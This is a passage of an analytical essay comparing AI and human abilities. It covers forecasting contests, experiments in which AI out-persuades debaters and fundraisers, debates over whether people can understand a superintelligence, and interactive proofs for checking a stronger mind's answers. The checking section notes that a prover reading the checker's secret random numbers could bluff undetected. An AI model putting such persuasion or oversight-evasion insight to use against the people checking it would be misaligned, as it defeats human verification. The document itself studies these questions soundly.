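The institute had projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026, so these results came slightly early. But they don't show that AI was better. A one-sided test of Cassi's system against the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the other leading systems had values of about 0.15. Tests like these can miss a real difference in either direction. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

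The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute estimated statistically how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems kept improving while the human standard stayed fixed. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it adds that the test leaves out teamwork among superforecasters and advanced ways of combining their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in these objections, but the second is directly relevant to a prediction about teams.

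Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest between a current team of its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their skill, and a team of ten leading bots. The table combines the results in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, with the earlier ones listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*. A negative score means the bots did worse than the Pros.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Significant lead for the Pros? |
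|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The ten Pros in the summer 2026 contest were ahead, but by so little that the lead could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of them beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the strongest bots were about level with the Pros.

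Both contests ended nearly even, but Metaculus is the better test of the prediction because it used a team of trained people in the same season. The bots had almost caught up after trailing by 20 points a year earlier. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI models would pass its Pros by mid-2027. If the Pros are near the floor, the bots' scores should level off at about the same point. The change between spring and summer was too small to show whether this had begun.

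AI systems took first, second and fifth places among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament that ended on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. In de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that he has abandoned his view of a year earlier that language models can't compete with the best people. But whoever finishes first in a large field in a single season is partly lucky, so one AI win is weaker evidence than a comparison of averages over many seasons.

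Some of these systems also use information that human forecasters may not have. The Hindustan Times reports that the British company Mantic gives its AI specialised datasets from behind paywalls. Developers can also have a bot forecast a past event using only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions and run it again. A person who knows the outcome can't forget it and practise on the same question. The extra data lowers the minimum error the AI could reach, and would do the same for a human team that bought it. Repeated practice helps the AI get closer to that minimum, whatever it is.

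### Can anyone beat the market?

Prediction markets are another way to look for the limit, because a price combines what many traders know. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price on its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price, after correction for the number of tests. Of those with enough resolved questions to assess, 442 scored worse than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

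Parity on market questions may therefore mean only that both sides stayed close to the price they saw, or it could mean that the price was already about as accurate as a forecast can be. A real advantage of 0.01 could also go undetected on a few hundred questions, and adjusting for 527 tests makes it even harder to detect.

Some traders appear to beat the market. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, gained 6 percent in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi by betting where its AI's forecast differed from the market price. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, though it isn't clear how much of that came from the company's AI.

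The second result is less impressive than it looks, because people notice the most successful traders. If every bet were fair, a trader would have at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million, so a market with tens of thousands of small traders could produce one such fortune by luck. Neither case shows whether AI can consistently beat the market, though a long run of modest profits would be better evidence than a single fortune.

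### What the contests leave out

Most of these results come from short-range forecasts. A new system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts, and a Metaculus Cup lasts a season. Neither period is long enough to show how well a system released in 2026 will forecast events in 2030. AI might be weaker at long range, where fewer past cases are relevant, or stronger, because it can compare more of those cases.

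Conditional questions are harder still to score. A government might ask how likely a war is if it imposes sanctions and how likely it is if it doesn't, but it can follow only one of these policies, so the forecast for the other can't be checked. People and AI systems could have equal Brier scores on ordinary questions even if one side were much better at forecasting the effects of a decision. The 2026 contests don't establish whether either side has this advantage.

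The questions also range well beyond geopolitics. ForecastBench includes share prices, and the Metaculus Cup included questions on whether American states or European countries would restrict data centres. An average over such different questions might hide an AI lead on economic data and a human lead on elections, or the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about geopolitical events, so testing it requires separate results for those events.

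### AI alone against people with AI

None of these contests compared an AI working alone with people who had the same AI. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI, so some of the "human" scores probably belong to assisted humans, but the results above don't show which. If the Pros didn't rely heavily on AI, unaided people were still about as good as the best bots, but if they did, we can infer little about unaided people from the Pros' narrow lead.

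A forecasting tournament in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) came closer to the comparison. It used 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. People and language models were given 500-word summaries with the projects' names removed and asked to predict which would raise the most. All the forecasts were made between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before the fundraising closed.

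The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average result of guessing.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best of three investors with MBA training | 0.45 |
| Combined judgements of 346 managers | 0.19 |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 |
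| Best investor combined with Gemini | 0.67 |
| Gemini combined with GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |

Combining the best investor's judgments with Gemini's made the ranking worse, while adding another strong model made it slightly better, though that gain was not statistically significant. The study combined these judgments mathematically, and the investors never saw the model's analysis and could not use AI. Someone working with the model might have accepted most of its rankings and changed only a few. Csaszar and colleagues accept that such collaboration could still help. Their result is a reason not to give a weaker forecaster a fixed share of the decision regardless of whether the override condition is met.

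The people in this test were not near the limit. Gemini put 79 percent of project pairs in the right order, compared with 67 percent for the best investor, so at least some of the investor's error was probably avoidable. With only 30 projects, the gap between their correlations was not quite significant at the usual level (p = 0.063). The managers ranked the projects poorly overall, but their top five raised 85 percent as much as the true top five, while the best investor's five raised half as much. People who are bad at ranking the failures may still be good at spotting the few big successes.

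The study is evidence against the general idea that people are close to the limit in forecasting, but not against the specific prediction, because it tested managers and investors on crowdfunding campaigns rather than trained forecasters on elections.

On questions where people and AI are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts could help. If two forecasters give probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the Brier score of their average is the average of their two scores minus (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²/4. If both score 0.20 and always differ by 20 percentage points, their average scores 0.19, which is better than either alone. So if the Pros and the best bots have equal scores but often disagree, combining what they know would remove at least some of their error. If averaging brought almost no gain, they would be either making the same forecasts or sharing the same blind spots.

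### Persuasion against debaters and fundraisers

The AI lead is much clearer in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

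The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to professionals. One group was selected through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research, and the most persuasive could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

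| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament-selected participants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All four leads were statistically significant. No individual person in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Of those who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

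To help the debaters catch up, the researchers then had 43 of them spend eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which was not significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

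The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of about the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, it replied in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The number of checkable factual claims it made fell under the limits from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more such claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were true.

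This result weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation more than their prediction. They consider speed irrelevant in most areas because few tasks require fast sequential calculation or reactions. Changing someone's mind in a text chat requires neither, yet producing a lot of relevant text quickly made a large difference. Even if slow writing counts as a minor human limitation, like the limited patience they mention, it accounts for nearly all of the AI's lead.

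The AI's lead may be smaller in other settings. The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or family doctor might do better than either the strangers or the AI. Nobody spoke aloud or met in person. Both effects had also mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points.

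### Did anyone act against their own interest?

People can change their opinion about a policy without giving anything up, so the first three experiments don't test the prediction. In the fourth, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company. The company had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

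The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave. When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can raise money better than professional fundraisers in a text chat, but it doesn't meet the self-interest condition. Giving to charity is against the donor's self-interest in the narrow sense that it leaves them with less money, but many donors want to help and would be glad to have given. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to tests with a £20 bonus, and in this experiment the most anyone could lose was £1. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe the donation as low-stakes.

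A fairer test would try to persuade people to do something they would later regret, such as sending their savings to a fraudster or giving a stranger their password. Researchers can't ethically cause that kind of harm. They could give participants a larger sum, let them lose it to a persuader in a game and return it afterwards, but participants who suspected they would get the money back would have less reason to be careful. Records of real fraud involve the right stakes but rarely include a matched group of human fraudsters for comparison.

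The experiment didn't test people who had AI help during the conversation, either. The debaters had AI coaching beforehand, but the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "simple automated tools" only in their forecasting prediction, but testing their wider claim about people using AI would require letting persuaders use it during the conversation. A persuader who forwarded the AI's messages unread would probably have almost the same effect as the AI. One who read a 294-word message before sending it would need more than a minute, so their replies would be as long as the AI's but slower. Because the researchers reduced speed and length together, we can't tell from their results how much of the AI's lead such a persuader would keep.

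The people being persuaded had no AI help. Their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation. An AI that checked each claim for them might have reduced the persuasive effect, or it might have made little difference if people respond mainly to the number of arguments. Resisting persuasion is as much a human ability as persuading others, and the comparison with AI-assisted humans has yet to be made for either.

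### How the predictions stand

By December 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's literal prediction about forecasting had not failed. The best AI systems had roughly caught up with trained people, but no contest had shown a meaningful lead over a good human team on geopolitical questions. Parity also fits the AI Futures Project's view, because an AI has to match people before it overtakes them. A clear and repeated lead over the Metaculus Pros on geopolitical questions would count against Narayanan and Kapoor. If the bots kept improving in other fields but stayed level with the Pros for several years, the idea that people are already near the floor would become much more plausible.

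Experiments have contradicted the claim that people are near the limit of persuasion, at least for opinions and small donations in text conversations with strangers. In these settings, AI outperformed world-champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The prediction remains untested because it is about persuading people to act against their self-interest. It may still be right if people resist much harder when they have something to lose, but its defenders now have to explain why AI's advantage would disappear as the stakes rise.

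## Whether people with tools could understand anything a superintelligence can

Irreducible error can limit a superintelligence's lead only where chance decides much of the outcome. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, has proposed a limit that would apply to every subject. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people can understand anything that any other mind can. If he is right, a superintelligence could know far more than people do, but nothing they couldn't learn.

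### Deutsch's argument

The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the main passages from the book. Deutsch also discussed the argument with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in Patel's *David Deutsch*. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. A brain is a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. The hardware of two minds can therefore differ only in speed and memory.
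3. Tools can make up the difference. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. People are universal explainers, which means that they can create any explanation that any mind could create.
5. So no mind, artificial or extraterrestrial, can understand something that people with suitable tools can't.

The argument's two main premises have very different support. Steps 1 to 3 depend on universal computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that one machine can imitate every other machine of the type he defined. Mathematicians have since defined computation in many other ways, but no workable definition has let a machine compute anything that Turing's machines couldn't. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out each step of a Turing machine, and so can compute whatever a computer can.

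Deutsch extends the principle to physics and holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. He uses this to argue that no thought needs special hardware. If one part of the brain produces love or mathematical insight, it does so by sending signals and releasing chemicals. A device that computed the same signals could replace that part, and could give the ability to someone born without it.

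Step 4 is a conjecture. For Deutsch, an explanation must do more than predict correctly. *Book Review* summarises his view that a good explanation accounts for the observations and is hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes when Persephone goes down to the underworld is easy to vary, because another god with another reason for leaving would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation, because changing the tilt would change the seasons it predicts.

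Nobody has proved that a mind able to run every program can also create every explanation of this kind. Deutsch believes that every interesting problem is soluble, but he told Patel that this is "a philosophical theory" that no experiment could refute. In the book, he says it is his guess that every true AI would be a universal explainer like us.

### A trillion steps by hand

Even the well-supported premise implies little about what people can do in practice. Suppose a computer runs a program of a trillion operations in one second. A person doing one operation a second by hand, without sleeping, would need about 31,700 years. The two are equivalent in the theory of computation because the only question there is what a machine could compute with unlimited time.

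Eight billion people could finish in about two minutes if the operations don't depend on each other, but they would still need 31,700 years if each operation needs the result of the one before. They would also make mistakes, and at a rate of one in every 10,000 operations, the calculation would contain 100 million errors.

Deutsch accepts limits of this sort. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Many versions of it would take longer to solve than the age of the universe.

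The same problem shows how little speed alone can help. A person who checks every possible trip at one a second can deal with 12 cities in a year. A machine a trillion times faster can deal with only 22, because the number of trips grows so quickly with each added city. Yet mathematicians have found methods that rule out most trips without checking them, and have used these to solve the problem for thousands of cities. A superintelligence would get much further ahead by having better ideas than by having a faster processor, so the gap depends largely on whether people could have or learn the same ideas.

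A person who gets the fast computer as a tool no longer needs the 31,700 years, but may get an answer without understanding it. One participant in the online discussion of Deutsch's book says he could in principle work out an enormous mathematical function by hand and be unable to make sense of the result. Another brings up the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The replies may be fluent, but the person doesn't know what they mean.

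Someone could run a superintelligence's program by hand in the same way and write down its every thought without having any of them. *Strong uncontainability*, an article about AI whose options people can't foresee, calls this a "trivial sense" in which people could understand such a mind. Like a team that always defers, the person would only be passing on the superintelligence's answer.

People who understand an idea can apply it to a new case, notice when a step looks wrong and work out a part they have forgotten. A contributor to the same discussion thinks he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic as a small child, but he wouldn't have known why he was doing it or been able to recover a rule he forgot. Deutsch doesn't claim that following a procedure amounts to understanding, which is why he needs step 4 as well as step 1.

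### Explanations too long for a lifetime

Understanding also takes time. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, suggests estimating how fast people can process information and then looking for tasks they couldn't learn in 120 years. That is about 3.8 billion seconds, so nobody could finish an explanation with five billion essential steps if each took a second to absorb.

People get around this by compressing what they know. A mathematician can use a theorem without going through its proof again, and an engineer can treat a whole engine as one part with a known output. But these examples don't show that everything a superintelligence understood could be compressed enough for a person to learn it in a lifetime.

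Some facts can't be compressed. Most long strings of digits, for example, have no description much shorter than themselves, so there is nothing about them to explain. A superintelligence could store more of these strings than a person could, but it wouldn't understand them any better. The difficult cases for Deutsch's view are explanations that are much shorter than the facts they cover but still too long for anybody to learn.

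He could reply that people can enlarge their own memory and speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain so easily, and nobody has yet come close. The reply also changes the comparison, because a person whose brain is mostly added hardware may be closer to a second superintelligence than to a human assisted by a laptop. One participant in the discussion of the book accepts that such a person could understand anything, but doubts that they could explain it to the person they used to be.

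Deutsch's claim that people can understand something doesn't imply that they will have learned it by the time they need it. Patel asked him whether American adults who can't add up a bank deposit slip could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, but they would have to want to, and some would first have to acquire much of a new culture. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work.

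### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn rejects step 4. In a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he described a mind as *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to understand that property or theory. Monkeys can't grasp some ideas that humans can, and McGinn saw no reason why humans should be able to grasp everything. More speed and memory wouldn't help a mind that can't form the necessary concepts.

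McGinn's main example is consciousness. He thinks some ordinary natural property of the brain explains it, but that people can't grasp what that property is. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not the brain, and studying the brain shows us only tissue, so he argues that neither method can give us the concept that would connect the two.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has made a similar suggestion with less argument behind it. He says there may be aspects of reality that human brains can't understand, just as chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch replies that if humans lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it. If they lack anything else, he argues, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

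The second half of the dilemma doesn't follow. Quantum theory can be explained, even though no chimpanzee will ever understand the explanation. Likewise, something could have an explanation that a superintelligence could understand but people couldn't. To rule this out, Deutsch has to show that there is only one threshold, between minds that can't explain most things and minds that can explain everything, and that people have already crossed it. He says in the book that other levels of universality are conceivable, but that he knows of no plausible argument for them and "tentatively" assumes there are none. That is a reasonable working assumption, but it isn't evidence that people have reached the highest level.

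Deutsch's better reply is that anyone who calls something impossible owes an explanation of why. Without one, the claim could be made about anything. Mathematicians have such explanations because they can prove that some propositions are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle them. But Deutsch told Patel that if physicists found an undecidable function in the laws of nature, they could still name it and study its properties, although they couldn't calculate its values.

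This works against Rees, who offers only an analogy, but less well against McGinn, who gives a reason for thinking the concept is out of reach. Deutsch would probably answer that people guess their theories and then test them, rather than deriving them from introspection or observation, and that physicists arrived at curved spacetime although nobody had ever seen any. When Patel asked whether he had a strong reason in principle to think that arguments like McGinn's were wrong, Deutsch said he didn't, and that he rejects them one by one as bad explanations.

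Neither side can settle the question with an example, because describing a truth that no human can conceive would require a concept that humans lack. One participant in the online discussion says that all we could ever notice is our own confusion.

### Strategies that people wouldn't recognise

A superintelligence could still surprise people with something they were able to understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) describes this weaker kind of gap than McGinn's. It calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in some domain if we can't keep all its possible strategies in mind or predict precisely what it can do there. For a beginner, a strong chess program is uncontainable in its choice of moves but easy to contain outside the game, because the beginner knows it won't knock the pieces over.

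*Strong uncontainability* goes further, to strategies that people wouldn't recognise as solutions even if they saw them in full. Its example is a person from the 10th century who wants to cool a house. They might suggest moving somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. They wouldn't suggest an air conditioner, and if somebody showed them the blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they don't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature or that electricity can drive a motor.

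How often this could happen depends on the domain. No agent, however intelligent, has an unrecognisable strategy at tic-tac-toe. *Rich domain* calls a domain "rich" if its known rules don't let us set absolute limits on what an agent could achieve. Its examples range, from least to most rich, from tic-tac-toe through chess and Go to the human brain, the internet and the real world.

The real-world evidence is mixed. People in the 10th century had the same brains as people in the 20th but couldn't have anticipated 20th-century technology. It would also be a coincidence if ours were the first generation with no important physics left to learn. But some of what we know looks secure. *Strong uncontainability* accepts that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent probably couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemists understand very precisely what such reactions can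 do.

The air conditioner example is consistent with Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers, because the 10th-century observer lacked facts that a good teacher could have supplied. If all superintelligent strategies were like this, people could understand every one of them after an explanation. But an opponent has no reason to explain its strategy before using it, and people may lose the contest before they work out the physics for themselves.

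Ordinary tools wouldn't necessarily help. A simulation contains only the physics its programmers put in, so a 10th-century simulator would have predicted that the air conditioner did nothing. To recognise the strategy, people would need a tool that already contained the missing facts or could discover them quickly. They could also build the machine and see whether the room got colder, which would check the result without explaining it.

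### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about a question close to Deutsch's. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people are highly specialised and seem general only to themselves. Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both remarks.

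LeCun's main example was chess, at which he said "we suck". Searching through many continuations takes more speed and memory than a brain has. Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said a general one can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

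LeCun and Hassabis were mostly answering different questions. LeCun was talking about what people do well with the brains they have, and Hassabis about what a brain could learn without those restrictions. Hassabis's position is close to Deutsch's first premise and has the same weakness, since "enough time" may be 31,700 years. LeCun's chess example fits Deutsch's third step, because a chess engine supplies speed and memory.

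An earlier example of LeCun's, which Yampolskiy quotes, is harder to answer. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut a baby's fibres and reconnected them at random, every signal would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The brain is built for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture, so its design suits some problems and not others.

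A tool could probably solve this problem, though. Neighbouring points in a picture tend to be light or dark together, so a computer could work out the original order from the signals and unscramble them. Yampolskiy's own examples are limited as evidence about assisted humans for the same reason. He lists tasks that he thinks no unaided person could learn, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or telling from a photograph of the retina whether somebody smokes. Narrow AI systems already did these things in 2020, so a person with one of them can get the answer, though perhaps without understanding how the system reached it.

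LeCun's side can also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, but it doesn't limit a superintelligence's lead on the problems people care about. Under the theorem, all methods of solving problems do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. The gap between people and a superintelligence is zero on that measure, but almost all of those problems are patternless, and nobody will ever need to solve them. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, points out that the problems that arise in our universe are a special selection.

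*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, restates his position a couple of months later. It describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities and proposes judging AI by how quickly and efficiently it learns important new tasks, including tasks humans can't do. By that standard, a person who would need 50 years to learn something isn't equal to a machine that learns it in an afternoon, even if both can learn it in principle.

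### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

One experiment has tested whether the best human experts can learn new ideas from a stronger machine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people didn't already have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games.

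AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a set of weights on those numbers, which gives each position a score for how strongly the concept is present. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, and compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play in each position with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for the simplest set of weights that scored the chosen line higher at every step, or lower if the plan was to avoid something.

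The researchers then tested whether each of the resulting candidates could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the relevant positions. The student trained on some examples of the concept and was then tested on new ones. This stage, including the requirement that the student not already know the concept, eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

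The researchers then tested whether the remaining concepts were new to people. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its weights more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games. This test removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving less than 2 percent of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

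| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, but the numbers of puzzles make it about 9.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move created a small weakness that made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Knowing the rules of chess was not enough for the grandmaster, a world champion, to see the point of the bishop move in advance. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the lesson on this concept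 and two of four afterwards.

The results are good evidence that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman machine has discovered, even without its cooperation, since the researchers took the concepts from inside the network. But the experiment was small, and its main account describes no control group. Grandmasters who practised on other difficult puzzles might also have improved, perhaps by learning to look for unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think players at this level already look for such moves.

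The statistics also look too favourable. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did worse on 2 and stayed level on 3, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts once, that mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. The improvement could still be statistically significant, though much less certain than the published figure suggests.

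The experiment also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers chose concepts that another program could pick up from a few examples, and searched only for concepts that a simple set of weights could represent. Other research suggests that the rest may be harder to learn. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar human concepts inside the network. In a different network of grandmaster strength, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, could detect human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones, which matter most for strong play.

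The grandmasters may also have learned to find the moves without gaining an explanation in Deutsch's sense. They studied examples, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero on fewer than half of the puzzles.

Five of the concepts brought no improvement. Humans may be unable to understand them, but four puzzles and a short lesson are also a poor way to learn anything difficult. Deutsch could always say that people needed more teaching, and McGinn could always reply that the concepts they did learn were ones humans are able to understand.

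## Checking a stronger mind's answers

People can often confirm that an answer is right without understanding how anyone found it. A completed sudoku takes a few minutes to check, whether a child or a superintelligence filled it in. If enough of a superintelligence's answers could be checked this way, people could use them safely even if Deutsch is wrong and some of its ideas are beyond human understanding.

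### Finding and checking

Suppose a logic puzzle has 100 yes-or-no variables and 400 rules, each mentioning three variables. One rule might require that A is true, B is false or C is true. To check a proposed solution, someone looks up at most three values per rule, or 1,200 in all. At three seconds each, this takes an hour with a pencil. In a blind search for a solution, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A computer trying a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

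As with the travelling salesman problem, though, much better methods than blind search exist, and good programs usually solve puzzles of this size quickly. Nobody knows whether such methods exist for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it. If P equalled NP, every puzzle with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved fairly quickly, and checking would lose its general advantage over solving.

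The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, may already have been disproved. It holds that the work needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a faster method with a machine-checked proof, and UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis would help review it. Even if the method works, P may still differ from NP. A method that took 2^√*n* steps for *n* variables would disprove the hypothesis, but it would still need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

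An AI can show that a puzzle is solvable by giving a solution, but showing that none exists can be harder, because nobody knows a form of written evidence for this that would always be short enough to check.

### Testing a prover with a secret coin

A checker who can ask questions can do better than one who only reads. The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A prover who knows the right relabelling can show it. Proving that none exists looks much harder, since 30 points allow more than 10³² relabellings.

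Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way round this in the 1980s. The checker has two graphs, A and B, and the prover claims they differ.

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The checker shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

Suppose A is a hexagon and B is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, but no relabelling turns one ring into two, so a competent prover answers correctly every time. If A and B were both hexagons with different labels, a shuffled copy could equally have come from either, and the prover could only guess the coin flip, with a 50% chance of being right. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

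As long as the coin flips stay secret, a superintelligent prover that bluffs has the same odds of fooling the checker as a stupid one. A prover that could predict the checker's random numbers, or read them from the checker's computer, could keep bluffing without being caught. The checker also doesn't learn why the graphs differ. In practice, programs can compare most graphs quickly, so the protocol matters mainly for what it shows about weak checkers.

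### IP = PSPACE

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. *IP* contains the problems for which a checker with limited time, who can use random numbers and question a prover of unlimited power, will accept true claims and almost never accept false ones. *PSPACE* contains the problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. In both cases, "limited" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This kind of questioning therefore works for everything in NP and probably much more, such as working out who can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

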